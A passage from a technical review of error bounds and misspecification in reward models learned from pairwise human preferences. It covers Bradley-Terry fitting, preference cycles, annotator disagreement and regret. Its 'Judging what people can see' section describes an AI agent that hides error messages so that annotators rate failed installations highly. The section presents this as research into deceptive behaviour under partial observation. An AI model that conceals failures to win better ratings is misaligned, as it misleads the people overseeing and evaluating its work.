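For large n this is close to a₀/γ, so it goes to zero like 1/√n. To rule out the large range, Chen and colleagues require B to be small enough that no two allowed parameter vectors are that far apart. A second perfect solution, such as −1 in the example, would lie in the large range.

Nobody can calculate this bound from data, because Σ_D and α depend on the unknown θ*. Theorem 2 therefore evaluates the gradients at θ̂, which gives a computable eigenvalue α̂. But this makes the noise harder to control. In Theorem 1, the noise and Σ_D contain the same gradients, so a direction with a lot of noise is also one with a lot of data, and the two largely offset each other. In Theorem 2 the gradients differ, so the proof has to limit each entry of the noise separately and then divide by √α̂. The term a₀ becomes

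(b₁/√α̂) √(8d log(2d/δ)/n).

Since α̂ cannot exceed 4b₁²/d, this is at least 30 times the original a₀ when d = 84 and δ = 0.05. Reducing it to that value would take about 900 times as many comparisons. The formula also still contains the derivative limits, which must hold for every allowed parameter vector and every trajectory, not just at θ̂.

### The HalfCheetah test

Theorem 2 is a reason to choose new comparisons that increase α̂. Chen and colleagues propose training a reward model on some initial comparisons, selecting new ones that raise the smallest eigenvalue as much as possible, and training again. Checking every possible set of new comparisons would take too long, so they suggest adding one at a time. During retraining, they require the smallest eigenvalue to stay above half its value at the start of retraining.

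The method was tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The reward model had 84 parameters and scored each step using the robot's current state, action and next state. The simulator's reward function supplied the preferences for 10,000 pairs. The first reward model learned from 100 comparisons. Two others each learned from 50 more, chosen at random for one model and by the new method for the other.

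| Training comparisons | Accuracy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 initial | 73.39% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 100 initial and 50 random | 77.43% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 100 initial and 50 chosen | 96.43% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training on the third reward model also produced a policy closer to one trained on the true reward than training on the second did.

This is a large gain from 50 comparisons, but it comes from one small task with no human annotators, and the table has no error ranges. The experiment compares the method only with random selection, and other active methods, such as asking about the pair with the most uncertain reward difference, might have done as well. Chen and colleagues report no values of α̂, so it is unclear whether the accuracy rose because the smallest eigenvalue did.

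The bound also does not explain the result. The paper gives no derivative limits for this network, so we can calculate only the simpler bound for a linear reward, a₀/γ. With d = 84, n = 100, δ = 0.05, λ = 0 and reward differences of up to 2, it is about 10.7. This is too large to be informative, because the true and learned differences both lie between −2 and 2 and the error can therefore never exceed 4.

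With 150 comparisons the bound falls to 8.8. It doesn't depend on whether the added comparisons are random or chosen, so it is the same for the model with 77 percent accuracy and the model with 96 percent. It falls below 4 only after about 720 comparisons and reaches 0.1 after about 1.1 million. The theorem also assumes that comparisons are drawn independently, but the method uses earlier choices to select new ones.

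### Which networks meet the conditions

The reward models in common use do not meet the condition that α is positive. Σ_D is an average of n outer products, so it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, and α is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and at most 1.2 million comparisons. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 26 million pairs.

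α can be zero even with more comparisons than parameters. Many networks, though not the HalfCheetah network, add a constant called a bias to their output. This constant cancels in every comparison, which makes α zero. The free scaling factors of ReLU units also make α zero. In addition, ReLU units have a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist, so the theorem needs a smooth alternative such as tanh.

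The limit on B is even more restrictive. Leaving out the terms in c₁ and c₂, which only make the condition stricter, Theorem 1 requires

α > 16 b₁b₂B,

whatever n and λ are. A network with a hidden layer cannot satisfy this. Its output weights multiply everything that the hidden layers compute, so when all the parameters are zero, a small change to a hidden weight has no effect on the reward. The gradient of qᵢ with respect to that weight is therefore zero at that point. Gradients of qᵢ change by at most 2b₂ per unit of distance, and θ* is at most B away from zero, so at θ* this gradient is at most 2b₂B. It is also at most 2b₁, like every other gradient of qᵢ. Its square is then at most 4b₁b₂B, and since α cannot exceed the average of these squares,

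α ≤ 4 b₁b₂B.

The two inequalities contradict each other, so the nonlinear part of the theorem does not apply to a network that trains both a hidden layer and the output weights, no matter how many comparisons there are.

One could repair this by centering the allowed region on a pretrained network's weights rather than zero, since the proof uses only distances between parameter vectors. This would suit fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues name as an inspiration. But the region would still have to be tiny. Because α is at most 4b₁²/d, the condition implies that a response's gradient changes by less than b₁/(2d) across the region. With 84 parameters, that is 0.6 percent of b₁. The theorem would then extend the linear lemma only to rewards that are very slightly curved.

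B and the derivative limits restrict the complexity of the reward functions because they determine how much the reward can vary, although Chen and colleagues claim that their bound places no such restriction. The number of parameters d also appears in all three coefficients of the quadratic.

### Bounding the function instead of its parameters

Another approach bounds only the learned reward's error in predicting people's choices. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), contains a simple bound of this type. It applies when training picks the model with the highest likelihood from N candidate models of people's choices, one of which is correct.

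Let P* be the true probability that a person picks the first response of a pair, and P the probability under a wrong candidate reward model. For each choice the person could make, we divide the candidate's probability by the true probability and take the square root. The average of this square root over the person's choices is at most 1 − (P − P*)²/2. For example, if P* is 0.5 and P is 0.7, the average is 0.979 and the bound is 0.98.

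Over n independent comparisons these averages multiply, so the average square root of the likelihood ratio is at most exp(−½ Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Pᵢ*)²). By Markov's inequality, the chance that the wrong candidate fits at least as well as the true one has the same limit. Adding up these chances over all N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected model P̂ satisfies

(1/n) Σᵢ (P̂ᵢ − Pᵢ*)² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n.

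Wu and colleagues omit a necessary factor of 2 from this bound, but the mistake does not change the rate. A further lemma extends the bound, with a larger constant, to new pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. With a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the root-mean-square error in the predicted probability is at most 0.058. Dividing by γ gives a bound on the reward difference.

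This argument doesn't use derivatives or an eigenvalue. In the one-parameter example, the parameter values 1 and −1 give the same function, so they count as one candidate. Adding an output bias to a network also creates no new candidates, because it doesn't change any predicted choice.

A network can represent infinitely many functions, but many of them are almost identical. The covering number of a class is the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the class to be within a chosen tolerance of one of them. According to Wu and colleagues, standard arguments extend the bound by replacing N with the covering number.

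The assumptions of Chen and colleagues are enough to bound the covering number. The reward changes by at most b₁ per unit of parameter distance, so a fine enough grid of parameter vectors covers the class. The logarithm of the number of grid points is at most about d log(1 + 2B/spacing). This gives a bound on the squared error of order d log n/n, which is the linear rate apart from the logarithm. The bound doesn't require a positive α, bounded second derivatives or a small B.

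The bound is no more useful for small datasets. For the HalfCheetah model, the logarithm of the number of points in a grid with spacing B/10 is about 256. With 100 comparisons, this makes the bound on the squared probability error 5.2, before allowing for the gaps in the grid. If reward differences cannot exceed 2, the squared error is at most 0.58, and the bound falls to that level only after about 900 comparisons.

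Like the data semi-norm, these bounds cover only pairs similar to the ones people compared. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues address this in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) with a coverage coefficient, which Chen and colleagues describe. Each reward function in the class has an average error in the reward difference between the best policy's responses and a set of reference responses, and a root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the first error to the second.

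Chen and colleagues object that nobody can compute the coverage coefficient, because it depends on the true reward and requires a search over the whole class. This is a fair criticism, and α̂ is easier to compute. But α̂ is positive only if the data covers every direction in parameter space, including directions that leave all rewards unchanged, so it is often zero. The coverage coefficient is large only if the comparisons miss something that affects the rewards of the best policy's responses.

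### Deep networks and the number of dimensions

Counting parameters gives no useful bound for a network with billions of them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead bases its bound on the smoothness of the true reward. It assumes that a fixed embedding turns each prompt-response pair into m numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is a smooth function of these numbers. A ReLU network learns this function from the comparisons. The network's size grows with the data, and larger networks can approximate smooth functions more closely, so the network doesn't have to represent the true reward exactly.

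Let s be the smoothness of the true reward, roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. Sun and colleagues also assume that few of the compared pairs have a nearly certain outcome. Specifically, the share of pairs in which one response is chosen with probability below t must be at most a constant times t^κ, for some κ between 0 and 1. This assumption is weaker than a strict limit on reward differences.

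If n is large enough and training comes close to the lowest possible loss, the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities is at most of order

n^(−(1+κ)s / ((1+κ)s + m)),

apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network. They cap the divergence for each pair, because a single overconfident prediction could otherwise make it infinite. On most pairs, the error in the reward difference shrinks like the square root of this expression, with a larger constant for pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. The learned reward therefore approaches the true reward, up to an added constant. Sun and colleagues present this as a theoretical foundation for training networks with the Bradley-Terry model.

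The exponent depends heavily on m. The table assumes that s = 2 and κ = 1 and ignores the logarithmic factors.

| Embedding dimension m | Exponent for the KL divergence | Data needed to halve the reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 times as much |
| 10 | 0.29 | 128 times as much |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | about 10⁶¹⁷ times as much |

For a linear reward, halving the error takes four times as much data in any dimension. With 4,096 dimensions, the theorem guarantees that the error eventually goes to zero, but too slowly for any dataset to reduce it noticeably. An exponent of 0.5 would require a true reward with about 2,048 well-behaved derivatives. The constants are just as extreme, since the proof relies on a result about network size whose limit on the number of nonzero weights includes a factor of 4,099 to the power of 4,099.

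A better proof would not improve the bound much, because a function that is merely smooth can behave differently in every region of the space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension. Splitting each of 4,096 axes in half produces 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ regions, and any dataset leaves nearly all of them empty. With κ = 1, the rate is the classical one for estimating a smooth function, and no method can improve on it without assuming more than smoothness.

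Real reward models learn much faster than this. In the experiments of Pukdee and colleagues, linear reward models on frozen Llama features reached 74 to 82 percent accuracy after 10,000 comparisons. Human preferences must therefore have more structure than the theorem assumes, at least for the kinds of responses in these datasets. The reward may be nearly linear in the features of a pretrained model, or depend on only a few of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. If that surface had ten dimensions and a theorem could use this fact, halving the error would take 128 times as much data, a large but conceivable increase.

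## The error left by a wrong model of human preferences

All the bounds that shrink to zero assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward, and that the fitted class contains this reward or can approximate it closely. If no reward explains people's choices, θ* does not exist. Training still produces a θ̂, which converges with more data to the best-fitting reward in the fitted class. The gap between that reward and what people prefer is the misspecification error.

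### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but only if they are as frequent as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, but inattentive annotators decide half of all comparisons by tossing a coin. People then pick A over B, and B over C, 69 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.80 for each pair. A should therefore be 1.60 above C, but people pick A over C only 74 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.05, so no reward fits all three pairs. If people compare the pairs equally often, fitting the model to unlimited data gives rewards of 1.26, 0.63 and 0. The order is right, but the differences are less than a third of their true size.

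The error bound for linear rewards still holds in such cases, but it bounds the distance to a different parameter. Its proof needs the noise in the gradient to average zero at the target parameter. Let θ† be the parameter with the lowest expected loss on the compared pairs. Because θ† is a minimum, the expected gradient cannot pull θ̂ away from it, and only sampling noise remains. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues' lemma bounds the distance between θ̂ and θ†. A developer with enough data for an error of 0.1 can be confident that θ̂ is within 0.1 of θ†, however far θ† is from people's preferences.

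### What training converges to

Pukdee and colleagues describe the best-fitting reward exactly in Theorem 5.2 of their paper on pairwise comparison data. Let p be the actual probability that people prefer y to y′, and let q = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) be the probability that a reward r predicts. Up to a constant factor, the expected training loss is

constant + average of [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

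where the average counts each pair in proportion to how often people compare it. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's choices in KL divergence, and it gives up accuracy on rarely compared pairs to gain accuracy on common ones.

An exact fit is possible if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every compared pair,

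(how often y beats y′) / (how often y′ beats y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The reward is then log h. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an equivalent test that uses closed loops of compared responses. An exact fit exists if the log odds of each response beating the next add up to zero around every loop. In the coin-toss example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55.

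Pukdee and colleagues also show that a reward model can fit the data exactly whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. Developers can arrange this by taking preferred responses from a strong language model and rejected ones from a weak one. If the strong model gives a certain answer 60 percent of the time and the weak one 20 percent, its reward is log 3, or about 1.1. But an excellent answer that both models give equally often gets a reward of 0. The reward fits the data exactly but measures the difference between two language models, which may not be what people value.

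### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. The log odds around the loop add up to 2.54, so no reward fits these preferences closely. The reward that training produces depends on which pairs people compare most.

| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, C–A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
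| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |

In the second row, the reward learned from unlimited data is 0.68 higher for A than for B and 0.34 higher for A than for C. It therefore ranks A above C and C above B, although people prefer C to A and B to C. With a million comparisons, the standard error of the difference between A and C is about 0.004, so the wrong order would look certain. The average KL divergence is 0.035, compared with 0.082 for equal sampling, because most comparisons are now between A and B, the one pair that the reward fits well. A closer fit to the data therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward represents people's preferences more accurately.

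Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) note in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that generated the compared responses. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate against that policy equals its actual win rate. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the reward ranks responses by how often they beat the policy's responses.

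In the cycle, a policy that mostly produces A leads to a reward that ranks C first. If developers train the policy on this reward until it mostly produces C, and then collect new comparisons, the new reward ranks B first. After another round, A ranks first again. Retraining the reward model on fresh responses would normally correct its errors, but here it could repeat this cycle forever.

The order can also be wrong without a cycle. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, A is the best response, B the second best and C the worst, and the majority is right about every pair. In one version, people pick A over either alternative 60 percent of the time but pick B over C 88 percent of the time, perhaps because C's faults are obvious next to B. If every pair is compared equally often, the learned reward ranks B slightly above A even with unlimited data, because B's wide margin over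 C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

The same paper looks for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis covers 32 models, 74 pairs of models and 15,001 votes, excluding ties. About 4.2 percent of the squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes, was cyclic, meaning no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average and would reach 4.2 percent less than one time in a hundred.

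The cycles are therefore probably real, but they are small. After a correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, which corresponds to an error of roughly 2 percentage points in the choice probability, compared with 20 points in the 70 percent cycle with equal sampling. The votes combine many prompts and voters, so they do not show how often people's preferences between individual responses form cycles.

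### Annotators who differ

Cycles can arise even if every annotator is consistent. If one third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Disagreement between consistent annotators cannot produce the 70 percent cycle, though, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so their average frequency cannot exceed two thirds. Some annotators would have to be inconsistent themselves, for example by judging some pairs on accuracy and others on style.

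Even without a cycle, a mixture of different annotators usually does not fit a single reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that this is true even if the model fits each annotator on their own. The coin-toss example is a case of this, since half the choices follow Bradley-Terry with rewards 4, 2 and 0, and the other half follow it with all rewards equal.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Their main example is the annotator's identity. They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often and the reward can be any function, the learned reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks candidates by their average win rate against all the others. *AI Alignment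 From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real reward models follow this rule only approximately, because they are trained on few of the possible pairs and have to generalize across prompts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Students compare answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes. The information is worth −1 to them, because it wastes a little of their time, and +10 to the other 20 percent, so its average value is +1.2. But if all users pick the answer that is better for them, they choose the one with the information only 20 percent of the time, and the learned reward for including it is −1.4.

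More data cannot correct this. If the information were worth only +2 to low-income students, its average value would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right, but the choices would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover even the order of the average values from unlimited comparisons. The order can be recovered when the deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Ordinary carelessness might meet this condition, but differences in income do not, because they affect answers about grants much more than answers about essay deadlines.

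People's choices are more informative if each person also makes mistakes. If every student follows Bradley-Terry, 41.5 percent of choices favour including the grant information when it is worth +10 to low-income students and 39.1 percent when it is worth +2, so the data can distinguish the two cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses such probabilistic choices to prove much tighter limits on how far average utility can fall below the best possible. However, a single Bradley-Terry reward would still favour leaving the information out in both cases.

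Pairwise comparisons also hide how annotators differ. If half of them rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, each response beats each of the others half the time. The same happens if everyone chooses at random. Complete rankings would distinguish the two cases, because B is always in the middle in the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the mix of annotator types and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

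Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. For Anthropic's dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, some annotators were asked to pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness. The combined model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent, although nobody had decided that this was the right balance between the two goals.

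### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

For tasks with many steps, the standard model assumes that people prefer the fragment of behaviour with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the fragment's regret:

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

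where V(s) is the highest total reward still achievable from state s. This is regret for a piece of behaviour, rather than for a policy as in the rest of the theory, and the formula applies to tasks without randomness.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal four steps away. In one fragment, the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each fragment sum to −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose between them at random. But the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 for the first and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 for the second. If choices follow the logistic function of the difference in regret, people prefer the first fragment 98 percent of the time.

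Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a grid, where players earn 50 points for reaching the destination and lose 50 for hitting a sheep. They taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the rules and then asked them to compare pairs of fragments. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and using it tended to produce better policies. Without the pairs that the researchers had added to help the summed-reward model, that model's policy did worse than random moves.

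The wrong assumption can be hard to notice because it may still fit the data perfectly. If people judge by regret, all their choices can still be explained as comparisons of summed reward, with a reward of r + V(next state) − V(current state) for each step. In the example, this reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. The learned reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping, which does not change the best policy.

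Comparisons between fragments of the same length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step, yet that constant can change which policy is best. Adding 2 to every step, for example, changes no predicted choice, but it makes each step towards the goal worth 2 and each step away worth 0, so a policy gains most by wandering forever without reaching the goal. The same ambiguity exists even if people really do judge by summed reward. A model based on regret avoids it, because its predictions change when the best decisions change.

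None of this affects comparisons of complete answers to one prompt. Knox and colleagues note that regret and summed reward predict the same choices if both fragments start in the same state, end the task and involve no randomness. The difference could matter when annotators judge a single turn in a long conversation, or part of an agent's work, because the benefit of a good step may come only later.

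### Judging what people can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study annotators who see only part of what an AI system did. They assume that the annotator forms a belief about the rest and chooses between behaviours according to the Bradley-Terry model, using the expected reward under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the standard method then learns how good each behaviour looks to the annotator.

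One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error 0, and a failure with a hidden error −1, because it is harder to fix. An annotator who sees a log without errors believes there is an 80 percent chance of success. The annotator therefore expects a reward of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8 and prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 98 percent of the time. The learned reward for hiding the error is 3.8 instead of −1.

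The loop test would not detect this error, because the choices follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each behaviour always produces the same observations, a policy that is best for the learned reward but not for the true one must do at least one of two things. It makes people overestimate its performance more than the truly best policy would, or it gives up some true reward to make a better impression, for example by cluttering the log with needless detail.

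Developers could correct for the annotator's belief if they knew it, but this does not always recover the true reward. In the example, they can learn only the weighted average of 3.8 for a clean log from the comparisons. A success worth 3.5 and a hidden failure worth 5 would give the same average. If the annotator sometimes sees logs that prove success, those comparisons determine the value of a success, and the value of a hidden failure then follows from the average. Lang and colleagues show that the ambiguity disappears in some tasks but is large enough in others to allow arbitrarily high regret.

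People may also miss something in plain view. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models this by multiplying the true reward difference by an attention factor, which can vary from pair to pair. An even split of choices can then mean that two responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people notice. If attention falls to a tenth, identifying the better response takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Labels from a few careful annotators can therefore be more useful than many labels made quickly.

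### Repairs and their costs

A general preference model takes both responses as input and directly predicts which one people prefer. It can represent a cycle, and the predictions it should learn do not depend on how often people compare each pair. But it does not provide a score to maximise, so Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. For the 70 percent cycle, this policy gives A, B and C each one third of the time.

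They argue that such a mixture also reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, three types of people are about equally common, and their combined preferences form a cycle. If the proportions change slightly, a policy that maximises the reward switches from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium changes only slightly. With a KL penalty, the difference is smaller, because the three rewards are nearly equal and so the trained policy would stay close to the reference policy.

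General preference models can also need more data than reward models. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compare the two for K responses to one prompt, with the same number of labels for every pair. They assume that a scalar reward is correct and that the probability of choosing one response over another is 1/2 plus the difference in their rewards. A reward estimate can use all the comparisons that involve a response, while an unrestricted preference estimate learns each pair separately. The bound on the largest error in any choice probability is larger for the preference estimate by a factor of order √K.

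For 100 responses and 100 labels per pair, their formulas guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the largest error is at most 0.25 for the preference model and 0.04 for the reward model. For four responses, the limits are 0.17 and 0.14. The actual difference between the two models' errors may be smaller than these limits suggest, especially for neural preference models, which share information between similar pairs. But if the misfit is only about 2 percentage points, as in the Chatbot Arena votes, the scalar reward could easily be more accurate at these sample sizes. In a strong cycle, more labels would not remove the scalar reward's error of 20 percentage points.

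Siththaranjan and colleagues use another repair, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of rewards for each response rather than a single score. The predicted rewards for the same response varied much more on the combined HH-RLHF data than on either half alone, so the method detected the conflicting instructions without any information about them. Scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13 percent, from 25 percent for the ordinary combined model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

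The size of this variation is hard to interpret because comparisons again leave the common scale of rewards and noise undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale with two extra labels per response, one showing whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84 percent chance of exceeding the first and a 50 percent chance of exceeding the second. If its reward follows a normal distribution, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation 1.

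They prove that both estimates converge to the truth if the model is correct. With thousands of features, however, the guaranteed rate is too slow to be practical, as it is in Sun and colleagues' bound for deep networks.

In experiments, anchors improved accuracy on one benchmark but not consistently on another. Fang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 comparisons, each labeled by several annotators. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy was 72 percent for Bradley-Terry, 73 percent for a model with variances but no anchors, and 78 to 82 percent for the three models with anchors. On PPE-P, two of the anchored models scored 56 and 58 percent, below Bradley-Terry's 59 percent.

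The anchors may not have helped by fixing the scale. Their labels came from an existing Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek language models, and the models without anchors did not have this information, so the improvement may come from copying stronger judges. Changing the common scale also does not affect which response has the highest average reward, so fixing it should not by itself improve accuracy. Comparing the method with a Bradley-Terry model that also learns from the extra labels would help show whether the improvement comes from the scale or the labels.

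All of these methods still learn from what annotators notice. A general preference model would correctly predict that people prefer the clean log, and a variance estimate would be small if all the annotators made the same mistake.

### Is there a single optimum to approach?

A learned reward can approach true human preferences only if those preferences are well defined. *Distortion of AI Alignment* takes the average utility of all users as the goal, and criticises standard training for serving a "mythical" representative user instead. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* supports a similar goal by showing that combining people's rewards with fixed weights is the only way to guarantee the same best policy for every set of rewards that fits the data.

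Formenti and colleagues favour a different single standard, the preferences of one decision maker. They argue that a preference probability should describe that decision maker's uncertainty about which response they prefer, not the share of people who prefer it. Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator, and point out that developers may ask annotators to follow a written constitution or specification. Someone has to choose the decision maker or write the specification, but disagreement between annotators is then mostly error in applying that standard, and it makes sense to ask how far the learned reward is from the right one.

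Munos and colleagues aim for an equilibrium that depends only on how often people prefer one response to another, so it exists even when preferences form a cycle and no single response is best. Nobody has to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. This is an advantage because comparisons often do not reveal strength, but it also means that the method ignores strength. When there are only two answers, the equilibrium always gives the one that most people prefer. In the Pell Grant example, it would never mention the grant, and neither would the policy that maximises the learned reward.

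The average-utility goal handles this example better if someone can measure how much the information is worth to each group. If the chatbot knows a student's income, it is often easier for developers to include it in the reward model's input, which splits the disagreement into two questions with clear answers. This works when people disagree because their circumstances differ. When people in the same circumstances want different things, someone has to decide how much weight each person gets, and an error bound can only measure how far the reward model is from the goal they chose.

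## When a small reward error yields a good policy

Suppose developers have settled on a goal and a true reward for it exists. Users experience the policy, not the reward scores. Whether a reward model with a small error yields a good policy depends on which responses the error affects.

### From reward error to regret

Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average learned reward. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest learned reward. Then Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*), so adding Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π*) to the regret can only increase it:

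regret = J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much the learned reward underestimates the true reward on the best policy's responses, and the second is how much it overestimates the true reward on the chosen policy's responses. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 3 and a learned reward of 2.5, while another has a true reward of 2 and a learned reward of 2.6. Training picks the second response. The regret is 1, which is within the inequality's limit of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

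The only reward errors that affect the inequality are errors in the reward differences between the two policies' responses. Errors on responses that neither policy gives don't appear in it, and a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels out.

The second bracket tends to be larger than the average error because training selects for high scores. If 100 responses are equally good and their learned scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is too high by 0.25 on average. With 10,000 responses, it is too high by 0.39. Selecting for high scores does no harm among equally good responses, but it also favours bad responses whose scores are much too high.

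### Errors in rarely tested directions

For a linear reward and a single prompt, let z be the difference in features between the best response and the chosen one. The inequality and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality together give

regret ≤ √(zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z) × ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ_D,

provided that Σ_D is invertible. The lemma of Zhu and colleagues limits the second factor. The first, which they also use to pick new comparisons, is large in directions that people rarely tested.

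Suppose one comparison in 10,000 tests whether a medical answer warns of a dangerous drug interaction, and the rest test brevity. Each pair differs by one unit of the feature it tests. The first factor is then 100 for the warning and about 1 for brevity. After a million comparisons between nearly tied responses, the standard error is 0.2 for the weight on the warning and 0.002 for the weight on brevity. The semi-norm error is only about 0.003, because it gives little weight to features that few comparisons test. A policy will therefore do well if its choices depend on brevity, but may not if they depend on the warning.

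### The four-response example

In the four-response problem from Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues, the error on the compared pairs vanishes but the regret does not. The problem has one prompt, and the true reward weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response, and its weight is included only so that the weights sum to zero, as the paper assumes.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward if a₂ beats a₃ (large n) |
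|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

People compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons, which gives information only about the second weight. Only the remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, gives information about the first. Although a₂ is worse, it wins that comparison 27 percent of the time. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight increases, and only the assumed limit on the length of θ, here B = 2, keeps the estimate finite. With large n, the estimated first weight is then about 1.36 instead of its true value, −1.

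If the first weight is positive, a₁ ranks above a₄ and a₂ ranks above a₃, so the policy picks a₁ or a₂ and its regret is at least 1. A direct calculation shows that the expected regret is above 0.26 for every n greater than 1. Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker bound of 0.1, and one step of their proof assumes that n is above 500.

The error of 2.36 in the first weight adds only 2.36/√n to the semi-norm, which is 0.024 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.0024 for a million.

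The example is extreme because the dataset grows without repeating the one comparison that matters. If any fixed share of the comparisons were between a₂ and a₃, even one in 10,000, the estimate would converge and the policy would eventually pick a₄. But datasets can grow in this lopsided way if developers keep collecting the same kinds of responses.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic method scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any parameter plausible given the data assigns it, then picks the policy with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues compute θ̂ and treat as plausible every allowed parameter whose distance from θ̂ is within the bound of their lemma. The resulting set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.

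If we ignore the limit on the length of θ, the worst-case score of a policy π has a simple form:

z_π·θ̂ − (lemma's bound) × √(z_πᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z_π).

Here z_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus a fixed baseline vector v. The baseline is needed because comparisons measure only differences in reward, so the reward of a single response can stay uncertain no matter how many comparisons people make.

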